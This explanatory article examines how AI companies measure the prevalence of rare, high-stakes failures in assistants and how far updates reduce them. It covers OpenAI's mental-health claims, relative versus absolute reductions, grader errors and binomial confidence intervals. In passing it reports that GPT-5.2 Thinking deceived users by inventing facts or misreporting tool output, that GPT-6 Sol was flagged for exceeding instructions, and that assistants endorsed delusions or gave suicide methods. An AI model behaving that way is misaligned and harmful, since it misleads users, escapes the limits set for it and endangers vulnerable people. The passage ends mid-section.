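# Measuring the Prevalence and Reduction of Rare, High-Stakes Failures in Deployed AI Assistants

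## What prevalence and percentage reduction mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which compose each reply afresh, so the same model can handle a question well one day and badly the next. Most bad replies waste a little of somebody's time, but a few could do serious harm. An assistant might describe a suicide method to a person who has just said they want to die, or agree with someone in a psychotic episode that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. AI companies have begun to publish estimates of how often these harmful replies occur and how far an update has reduced them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, OpenAI estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% across several mental health areas.

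Such failures are rare and scattered across an enormous number of harmless conversations, but the number of people involved is still large. Dataconomy (2025) reported, from OpenAI's figures, that more than a million people a week had ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then. By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

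Rare failures are hard to count. Someone who reads a thousand randomly chosen conversations may well find no suicidal user, let alone a bad reply to one. Waiting for complaints doesn't solve this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures forbidden content, notes that people under-report many harms and sometimes don't report content they went looking for. A user whose delusion the assistant has just endorsed is probably even less likely to complain. Public registers of failures don't solve the problem either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as talk), warns that none of its counts estimates prevalence, because its totals depend on who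 chooses to publish and an incident gets one record whether it had one victim or thousands.

A reader who has found the right conversation may still not know how to label it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right reply is not always clear-cut. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone considering an overdose. Earlier messages sometimes make the intention clear, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. A person who grades only the last exchange can miss the failure.

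### A rate in two parts

Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users in which something occurs. A prevalence figure means little unless its publisher states what counts as an occurrence, what the figure is a share of, and what period it covers. Dobi and colleagues specify all three for Pinterest, defining prevalence as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, as that policy stood on that day.

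For an assistant it helps to split the rate of bad replies into two factors. Call a conversation sensitive if a bad reply in it could do serious harm, and a message sensitive if it shows the signs that make a conversation so. The conditional failure rate is the share of replies to sensitive messages that are bad. Then, if each message gets one reply:

*failures per message = share of messages that are sensitive × conditional failure rate*

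Suppose that 0.05% of messages are sensitive and that 10% of the replies to them fail. Out of 100,000 messages, 50 are sensitive and 5 of those get a bad reply. If an update cuts the conditional failure rate by 65%, from 10% to 3.5%, the 50 sensitive messages produce 1.75 bad replies on average. The examples below use the same assumed numbers.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose the same multiplication as a way to make test scores more realistic. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm, which leaves 2.2% unrefused. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, such requests made up about 0.05% of the total. The product is roughly 1 in 100,000. It is a useful order of magnitude, but its two factors come from different places: the 2.2% describes prompts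 from a test, the 0.05% describes what real people typed. The multiplication gives a true rate only if the failure rate holds for the same kind of message that the prevalence counts. (Refusal is also a doubtful stand-in for a good reply. A suicidal person who gets a flat refusal and nothing else has arguably met a failure.)

Both factors are worth reporting separately. The conditional failure rate is what matters to a person in crisis, who is already in the sensitive conversation. The product of the two factors is needed to estimate how many bad replies a service sends. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, both fell below the study's standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time in suicide-attempt scenarios. They estimated 46,200 relevant interactions a month for the OpenAI model and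 2,300 for the Anthropic one. These estimates rest on rough assumptions about who uses which model, but if they are roughly right, the same failure rate produces about twenty times as many poor replies on the larger service.

### Relative and absolute reductions

The assumed update can be put in several ways, all of them correct:

- Bad replies to sensitive messages fell by 65%. This is the relative reduction: the fall divided by the starting value.
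- The conditional failure rate fell by 6.5 percentage points, from 10% to 3.5%.
- The failure rate over all messages fell by 0.00325 percentage points, from 0.005% to 0.00175%.
- In a service that handles a billion messages a week, bad replies fell from 50,000 a week to 17,500.

*Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) recounts how a British committee warned in 1995 that a new type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of thrombosis by 100%. The absolute risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of 35 studies, found that people perceive a reduction as larger and more persuasive when it is stated in relative rather than absolute terms. Health professionals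 did no better than patients. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the studies measured what people went on to do.

A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting failure rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% is a 65% reduction, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.35%. An assistant that had always failed 1% of the time would have no reduction to report, but it would still fail less than a third as often as one that had improved from 10% to 3.5%.

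The absolute figure can also mislead. Five failures per 100,000 messages sounds negligible mostly because 99,950 of those messages were never dangerous. A company could make almost any type of failure look rare by dividing the number of failures by all traffic. The relative figure is the same whether the denominator is all messages or only sensitive ones, provided the share of sensitive messages hasn't changed. The conditional failure rate before and after, reported with the prevalence, is probably the most informative.

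Companies create another ambiguity when they report a gain in good replies instead of a fall in bad ones. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%" on its internal tests, but gave no starting value. A 50% gain could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third (from 60% to 40%), or that they rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three quarters (from 40% to 10%). If the company meant 50 percentage points, the reduction in failures would be different again. A reader can deduce little more than that the earlier model gave a safe reply in at most two thirds of these deliberately hard cases, since a higher starting value leaves no room for a 50% gain.

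### Messages, conversations and users

The size of a rate also depends on the unit, because bad replies cluster. A person in crisis sends several messages in a row, and a model that responds badly to the first is likely to respond badly to the next. In a hypothetical week, 40,000 users send 2 million messages in 200,000 conversations. At the rates above, 1,000 messages are sensitive and 100 of the replies to them fail. We assume that those 100 bad replies fall in 50 conversations with 40 people, and that the 35 bad replies after the update fall in 30 conversations with 28 people.

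| Unit | Affected before | Affected after | Rate per 100,000 before | Rate per 100,000 after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 35 | 5 | 1.75 | 65% |
| Conversations | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| Users | 40 | 28 | 100 | 70 | 30% |

In this invented case, the update did more to stop the model from repeating a mistake within a conversation than to stop it from making the mistake in the first place. A company could truthfully announce a 65% or a 30% reduction, and which figure matters more depends on the harm. The number of affected users is the better guide when one reply with a suicide method is enough to do the damage, but the number of bad replies also matters when the danger comes from weeks of agreement with a delusion.

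The same effect partly explains why OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for signs of suicidal thinking were 0.15% of weekly users but 0.05% of messages. A share of users also needs a stated period, because more people have at least one sensitive conversation in a year than in a week. Converting the weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how many people have such conversations in more than one week.

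The failure rate per message can change even when safety does not. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the extra messages are all about spreadsheets, and each person still gets as many bad replies a day as before, the failure rate per message among those people falls by a third even though they are no safer.

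### Where a reduction can come from

Better replies are the obvious explanation for a falling failure rate, and the one readers are likely to draw from an announcement. Replies can improve without a better model. For example, OpenAI's listed changes for 2025 included rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Users benefit from this just as much, but a lower failure rate in live traffic then reflects the whole system. Tests of the model alone, which OpenAI runs without its system-level safeguards, may give a different result.

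The rate per message also falls if sensitive conversations become a smaller part of the total. In the running example, a drop in their share from 0.05% to 0.0175% would reduce failures from 5 to 1.75 per 100,000 messages even if the model's replies were no better. This could happen because many programmers started using the assistant, or because distressed users who had found it useless left. The new programmers wouldn't change the conditional failure rate, but the departures would lower it if the users who left were those whose conversations the model had handled worst.

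The failure rate also depends on the guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that companies write to define which conversations are sensitive and which replies count as failures. A looser standard for replies lowers the rate directly. A wider definition of "sensitive" can also lower it, but less visibly. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 sensitive messages got bad replies. If the company also includes 2,000 milder messages, such as those about ordinary sadness, and only 5 of them got bad replies, the conditional failure rate falls from 10% to 3.5% (105 out of 3,000). That is a 65% reduction, although no reply has changed and the number of failures counted has risen.

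A company can change its definitions in good faith, and it should revise them as it learns more about a problem. OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change materially as its taxonomies and methods developed. In its August update on GPT-5.6, it also cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally should not compare new scores directly with those in older system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release). The remedy is to judge old and new replies under one fixed taxonomy and publish the comparison.

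### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and confidence intervals

No company can have people read every reply, so most figures depend on a grader, a language model prompted to judge whether a reply is a failure. A grader can miss failures or flag acceptable replies. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of failures that the grader catches. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are failures.

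A grader with high sensitivity and specificity can still have low precision, because precision also depends on how common failures are. In a million replies containing 50 failures, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 45 of the failures but also flags about 10,000 acceptable replies, so fewer than one flag in 200 is correct. If the same grader is used only on the 500 replies to sensitive messages, which contain the same 50 failures, it again catches 45 but wrongly flags only 4 or 5 replies, so about nine flags in ten are correct. This is a practical reason to find the sensitive conversations first and grade the replies afterwards. Searching for those conversations presents the same difficulty, because they are also rare. OpenAI compares the search to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

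A confidence interval accounts for chance in which replies are sampled. If someone grades 200 replies from sensitive conversations and finds 20 failures, the sample rate is 10%, but another 200 would have given a somewhat different rate. The 95% confidence interval here runs from roughly 7% to 15%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The interval doesn't account for other errors, so if the grader misses half of all failures, or the sample leaves out the longest conversations, it can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

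Companies and researchers get their evidence from counts in production traffic (the real conversations people have with a deployed assistant) and from the judgments of automated graders and clinicians. They also test models on deliberately difficult prompts, conversations with simulated users, and replayed openings of real conversations. For failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size, they extrapolate statistically, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several recent methods.

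## OpenAI's claim of a 65 to 80 percent reduction

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It announced the results on 27 October in the post that gave the 65% to 80% estimate. It published more test scores the same day in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The post covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance (an attachment to the assistant at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations). For each area, OpenAI estimates how many users and messages show signs of the problem, and how far bad replies fell in production traffic. It also had clinicians compare replies from the new version of GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the default model in August. An automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000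 difficult conversations per area.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated cut in bad replies, production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Cut in bad replies against GPT-4o, clinicians | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
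| Good replies on difficult conversations, automated grader | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| The automated scores as a cut in failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The last row is a conversion that OpenAI did not publish. If good replies rise from 27% to 92%, failures fall from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%.

The new model had 39%, 65% or 89% fewer failures in conversations about psychosis and mania, depending on the method. Responses about self-harm improved the most in the clinicians' comparison but the least on the automated test. The headline range of 65% to 80% comes only from the production estimates.

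OpenAI estimated that the new model gave undesirable responses 65% less often, but Dataconomy reported that it gave desirable ones about 65% more often. If 10% of responses were undesirable to begin with, a 65% reduction would raise the share of desirable responses from 90% to 96.5%, making them only about 7% more common.

The prevalence rows count people and messages that show signs of a problem, whatever the assistant replied. OpenAI did not estimate how many of these people received a bad reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into about 560,000 people a week for psychosis and mania and 1.2 million for emotional reliance. These groups overlap with each other and with the million or more users who show signs of suicidal planning, so the numbers can't be added to get a total. For suicide, the user share covers only explicit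 signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how many such messages a person in crisis sends.

### Two baselines

The production estimates compare the October model with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. This difference makes it harder to explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement. OpenAI reported in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that GPT-5 had already reduced non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining failures, the new model should fail at least 74% less often than GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.35 leaves 26%), but the clinicians found a 39% reduction.

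The automated test is even harder to reconcile with the clinicians' result. On that test, the October model failed 8% of the time and the August GPT-5 failed 73% of the time. If the clinicians had used the same conversations and standard, their finding that the October model failed 39% less often than GPT-4o would mean that GPT-4o failed about 13% of the time. The August GPT-5 would then have failed more than five times as often as the model it replaced, which contradicts OpenAI's earlier claim.

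The most likely explanation is that the conversations and standards differed. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which tends to make the old model look worse and the improvement look larger than in ordinary use. The clinicians also judged challenging conversations, but may have judged replies more strictly than the grader did. The percentages could all be right, but a reader can't combine them or use one to check the size of another.

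Even the three production estimates differ in what they describe. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI credits the update with a 65% cut in "challenging conversations related to mental health issues". For self-harm, it reports a 65% fall as it "rolled out additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure includes the effects of measures outside the model. The estimate for emotional reliance mentions neither challenging conversations nor additional safeguards. These differences may only be loose wording, but someone trying to reproduce the estimates would need to know whether they are.

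### The self-harm scores

The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance match the post's once rounded down, but its self-harm scores don't. It gives two, labelled "intent" and "instructions", and the earlier model scores above the post's 77% on both. No weighted average of 87.4% and 80.5% can produce 77%, so the post must use a different test, a different version of the test or a different earlier model.

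Two weeks later OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included new scores for the same August and October models.

| Self-harm test | Earlier GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October post | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| October addendum, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| October addendum, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| November card, intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | none |
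| November card, instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

On the intent test, OpenAI's October results showed a 47% cut in failures, but its November results showed no cut for the same models. OpenAI did not explain the difference in the November card. In October it had warned that its new tests might change, but it had listed only the mental health and emotional reliance tests as new.

The August model's emotional reliance score also rose, from 50.7% to 68.8%. The conclusion still holds here, because the October model scored 98.6% on the later version and the cut in failures is about 95% on either version. The improvement on difficult mental health conversations is similarly stable, at 90% in October and 93% in November. The evidence for a large improvement on OpenAI's own tests is therefore good in those two areas and much weaker for self-harm, where a single bad reply is perhaps most likely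 to be fatal.

### What "do not fully comply" includes

The production estimates concern replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies". That category is wide enough to include both a kind, sensible reply that omits a helpline and a reply that describes a suicide method. Suppose that 100 replies fail to comply, of which 90 have minor faults and 10 are dangerous. A 65% reduction, the low end of OpenAI's range, could mean that an update removed 65 of the replies with minor faults and none of the dangerous ones, or that it removed all 10 dangerous replies and 55 of the others.

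OpenAI also describes the same scores in two ways. In the post, 92% is the share of replies that comply with desired behaviour. In the addendum, the matching score of 0.926 is the share that are "not unsafe", meaning that the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. These standards differ, since a cold or useless reply to a frightened person can stay within the policy. The blogger thezvi objected similarly in *GPT 5.5* that the mental health scores in a later card measure whether the model violated the policy, when what matters most is whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

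### What the announcement leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged several of the limits. It called its prevalence figures initial estimates and warned that, because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It stated that error rates on the difficult tests don't represent average traffic, that clinicians sometimes disagreed, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It also later ran its new tests on the August model, which is better than comparing scores from different tests. Production traffic, automated tests and clinicians' ratings all point to an improvement, which would be surprising if there had been none.

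However, the three sources are not fully independent. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in a taxonomy could make the model worse while its score rises. The clinicians are a partial check on this. OpenAI calls them independent, but they belong to a network that it built, and some members of that network wrote ideal replies for the project. OpenAI did not say whether those members also rated the models, or whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

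A reader who wants to know how much safer ChatGPT became would also need several things that are in neither document:

- The starting rate and the counts. OpenAI did not publish how many production replies it judged, how many were bad before and after the update, or what share of sensitive conversations that was.
- Confidence intervals. For the production estimates these can't be worked out without the counts. The clinicians' samples allow a rough guess. The three values of n add up to 1,814, which fits OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so they probably include both models. If half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania came from each model, and 40% of GPT-4o's were bad, the 95% interval for the 39% cut would run from about 23% to 51% (treating the replies as independent). If only 10% of GPT-4o's were bad, it would run from a 64% cut to a slight increase.
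- The sampling method. OpenAI did not describe how it found the sensitive conversations in production traffic, which dates it compared, or whether one person could contribute many replies. A filter that finds only the most explicit conversations would leave out those where the danger is hardest to recognise.
- The grader's errors. The post has no sensitivity or specificity for whatever judged the production replies. A grader that knows the old model's typical mistakes but overlooks the new model's would exaggerate the improvement. Checking it against clinicians is harder than it sounds, because they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.
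- Severity. A separate count of the most dangerous replies would show whether they fell as fast as the rest.

The test conversations are also private. The addendum's scores come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult tests. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish real conversations with suicidal people, even with the names removed, but it could publish sample sizes or error rates without compromising anyone's privacy.

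### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's post of 14 May 2026 describes the training to connect requests with earlier signs of distress and introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant warnings from one conversation to another. OpenAI reports that safe-response performance in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

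None of these figures has a starting rate, and even with one, "improved by 50%" would have at least two natural readings. If 60% of replies were safe at first, a 50% increase in safe replies would leave 10% of replies failing. A 50% drop in failures, the reading in line with OpenAI's October estimates, would leave 20% failing.

The wording favours the first reading, because the post refers to safe responses, not failures. On that reading, the old model would have scored at most two-thirds in long conversations about suicide. In the tests across several conversations, it would have scored at most 66% for harm to others and 72% for suicide. These would be rather low scores, although OpenAI designed the tests to be hard. If OpenAI meant a cut in failures, the old model could have started at 60% or at 95%. The post does give a sample size for a less important result, the factual accuracy of the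 safety summaries, which scored 4.34 out of 5 in more than 4,000 evaluations.

Scores from other tests neither confirm nor refute the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, compares the original GPT-5.5 Instant with a "May Update". The share of acceptable replies about self-harm rose from 84.4% to 87.5% on a fixed set of difficult conversations, and from 83.9% to 85.2% in conversations with simulated users. Failures fell by about 20% and 8%, respectively. But OpenAI doesn't state whether this is the update described in the post. The tests in the post also concentrated on danger that becomes clear only over time, and a model could improve a lot on those cases but only slightly on others.

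### Production figures since October

The October estimates would be more useful if OpenAI had repeated them for each new model, so that outsiders could track the rates over time. Its later system cards discuss live traffic, but often without figures. The November card for GPT-5.1 includes early results from A/B tests, in which some users get a new model while others keep the old one. On difficult mental health conversations, the failure rate of GPT-5.1 Instant was about double that of the October GPT-5 (11.7% against 5.6%), but in live traffic the new model seemed slightly better. OpenAI gave no rates for the live results and warned that they had "wide error bars", because bad replies are rare and the A/B tests were fairly small.

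Later cards follow a similar pattern. *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse self-harm scores on OpenAI's tests but no observed increase in undesirable replies during online experiments. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports no observed increase for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. So does the August card for GPT-5.6, even though one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed three times as often as its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm (9.9% against 3.3%). OpenAI called that increase statistically significant and promised to investigate why its tests and live results disagreed. Without a rate or an interval, "did not observe an increase" could mean that the rate stayed flat or that the experiment was too small to detect a rise.

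OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does include absolute rates. Before release, the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. It published the share of replies that did not violate each policy. Converted into violations per 100,000 replies, the results are:

| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Cut |
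|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 5.4 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 | 25% |
| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 41% |

This is much more informative than a percentage alone, but it doesn't continue the October series. The rates apply to models that reason before they answer, not to the default chat model. They don't account for the effect of ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in actual use. They also measure policy violations rather than replies that don't fully comply, and they have no confidence intervals.

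The new rates also do not fit the old prevalence figures. In October OpenAI estimated that 10 messages in 100,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that still held, 5.4 violations per 100,000 would mean that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a bad reply to more than half of those messages. That seems unlikely for a model that scored 97.5% in difficult simulated conversations about mental health. More likely, the mental health policy covers a wider range of conversations than the October figure, or people use the reasoning models differently.

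OpenAI's next system card, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), charts similar estimates. In it, OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases". It had found that GPT-5.4 Thinking's original replies and its regenerated replies to the same conversations produced different rates. This is a reason for caution about the table above, because its column headings suggest that it compares GPT-5.2's original replies with GPT-5.4's regenerated ones.

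OpenAI has published fuller figures for other kinds of failure. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, for example by inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives counts for a related model, GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its own coding tasks and counted the actions that a grader flagged at severity 3 or higher, such as serious cases of exceeding instructions. GPT-6 Sol received 42 of these flags and its predecessor received 66, a reduction of 36%. Readers can use these counts to estimate a 95% interval for the reduction, which runs from about 6% to about 57% if the flags are independent. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate such an interval for the 65% reduction in bad replies to suicidal users.

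## How many conversations it takes to measure a rare failure

The interval for GPT-6 Sol's coding flags can be calculated from just two numbers, 66 and 42, and the size of the test, 50,319 tasks, hardly affects it. For any rare failure, the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. The number of conversations matters because it takes so many to find a few failures. We assume for now that the grader never makes a mistake. Chance alone still limits what a sample can show, and grader errors limit it further.

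### Counting failures in a random sample

The standard model for such a count is the binomial distribution. If each of N messages has the same probability p of getting a bad reply, independently of the others, the chance of finding exactly k bad replies is

*P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ*

The average count is Np. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from the average, is √(Np(1 − p)), or very nearly √(Np) when p is small. In the running example p is 5 in 100,000, so 100,000 random messages contain 5 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. About one sample in four contains at most two failures or at least eight. The count can easily double or halve from one sample to the next even if the assistant hasn't changed.

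The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate p̂ = k/N plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). It works badly for rare failures. Three failures in 100,000 messages give a range from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, which includes impossible negative rates. A sample with no failures gives a range from zero to zero, even though the true rate may be higher. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also found that one extra observation can make the interval much less reliable. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. The drop occurs because, at 592, a sample with exactly one failure produces an interval that ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one failure.

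One of the alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every value of p that the observed count doesn't contradict, and it judges each value by the standard deviation which that value implies. With z = 1.96, the formula is

*(k + z²/2) / (N + z²) ± [z√N / (N + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4N))*

For rare failures in a large sample, this interval is approximately (k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)) / N. Five failures in 100,000 messages give an interval from 2.1 to 11.7 per 100,000. The table shows how the interval narrows as N grows if the observed rate stays at 5 per 100,000.

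| Messages read | Failures found | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 2.1 to 11.7 |
| 400,000 | 20 | 3.2 to 7.7 |
| 2 million | 100 | 4.1 to 6.1 |
| 8 million | 400 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many messages.

The Wilson interval's lower limit is too high when the failure count is very low. After a single failure it is about 0.18/N, and Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with 0.05/N. One bad reply in 100,000 would then be compatible with any rate from 0.05 to 5.7 per 100,000, a more than hundredfold range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. That threshold is too low for rare failures, because a million messages with only three failures are still a small sample for the normal approximation.

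### When the sample contains no failures

A sample with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, p. The chance that N independent messages contain no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and said it holds for samples larger than 30.

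So 100,000 messages without a bad reply can't exclude a rate of 3 in 100,000. In a service that handles a billion messages a week, that rate would mean 30,000 bad replies a week. The improved assistant in the running example, which fails 1.75 times per 100,000 messages, would produce a clean sample of 100,000 about one time in six. (The rule gives a one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval puts the upper limit at about 3.8/N, so two analysts can report different limits for the same clean sample.)

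The rule also shows how large a test must be to have a good chance of catching a failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations. They noted that one failure in that sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but that the true rate must be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

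Social media companies have faced the same problem. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019) explained that samples of content views often contained few or no violations of the suicide and self-injury policy, so the company could not estimate a rate. It gave an upper limit of 0.04% instead, or 4 views in 10,000. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give the same limit. Doubling the sample would halve the limit even if nothing on the site had changed, so a falling upper limit is poor evidence of a safer product. *Prevalence* (2025), the current guide to these figures from Facebook's parent company, Meta, notes that small changes in a limit between reports may not reflect any actual difference.

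Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour developers would almost never observe in testing can occur regularly once a model is in wide use. If one message in a million leads to a failure, a sample of 100,000 messages will contain no failures about 90% of the time, but a service handling a billion messages a week will produce about 1,000 failures in that week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires 3 million messages without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in that limit requires ten times as many, so researchers have turned to extrapolation for the rarest failures.

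### The interval for a percentage reduction

A claimed reduction involves two uncertain counts. Suppose that someone reads equally large samples before and after an update and finds *a* failures in the first and *b* in the second. The rate ratio RR is b/a, and the relative reduction is 1 − RR. The usual 95% interval for the ratio is

*exp(ln RR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))*

The calculation uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. On the logarithmic scale the errors are roughly symmetrical, and the variance of the logarithm of a rare count is about one divided by the count. Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical trials recommends this transformation for rates of rare events. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* gives a fuller version of the formula that subtracts 1/N for each sample,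 but the subtraction makes no visible difference when N is in the hundreds of thousands. If the samples differ in size, RR is the ratio of the two rates and the rest of the formula stays the same.

If there are 40 failures before an update and 14 after it, the ratio is 0.35, a 65% reduction. The square root of 1/40 + 1/14 is 0.31, and 1.96 times that is 0.61, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the ratio by 1.84. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.64, and the reduction from 36% to 81%.

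These counts leave little doubt that the failure rate fell. If the update had made no difference, each of the 54 failures would have been equally likely to turn up in either sample, and a split as uneven as 40 to 14 would occur less than one time in a thousand. The size of the reduction is much less certain. A company with this evidence could truthfully report a best estimate of 65% even if the true reduction were barely more than a third.

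The 1954 Salk polio vaccine trial shows how large a study medicine has needed for a similar question. McGill University's *BIOS601* course notes (2022) list 115 cases of paralytic polio among 201,229 children who received a placebo and 33 among 200,745 who received the vaccine. That is a 71% reduction, and the formula gives an interval from 58% to 80%. The rate of paralytic polio in the placebo group was about eleven times the assumed rate of bad replies per message.

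At 5 failures per 100,000 messages, a 65% reduction would come with these intervals:

| Failures before and after | Messages read each time | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 7 | 400,000 | 17% to 85% |
| 40 and 14 | 800,000 | 36% to 81% |
| 100 and 35 | 2 million | 49% to 76% |
| 400 and 140 | 8 million | 58% to 71% |

Reading 800,000 messages at one minute each would take a person nearly seven working years, and the second sample would take just as long, so almost nobody will do this by hand.

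The formula doesn't work if the second sample has no failures, because 1/b is then infinite. Cochrane's handbook allows adding 0.5 to each count. For a fall from 5 failures to none, this rough correction gives an interval from a cut of more than 99% to an increase of 64%. The interval includes an increase despite the observed 100% reduction because chance alone can produce a split this uneven. Five failures that are each equally likely to land in either sample will all land in the same one about one time in sixteen. According to Cochrane, if neither sample has any failures, the comparison gives no information about the ratio. Each sample still gives an upper bound on its own failure rate.

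The same arithmetic helps in interpreting OpenAI's statements that it observed no increase in undesirable replies during live experiments. If the old model fails 5 times per 100,000 messages, an experiment needs about 490,000 messages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model fails twice as often. Detecting a 20% increase with the same probability takes nearly 9 million messages from each.

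### Several failures from one person

All of these intervals assume that messages are independent. Because bad replies cluster, the intervals are often too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, gives a standard correction from survey statistics, Kish's design effect:

*design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)*

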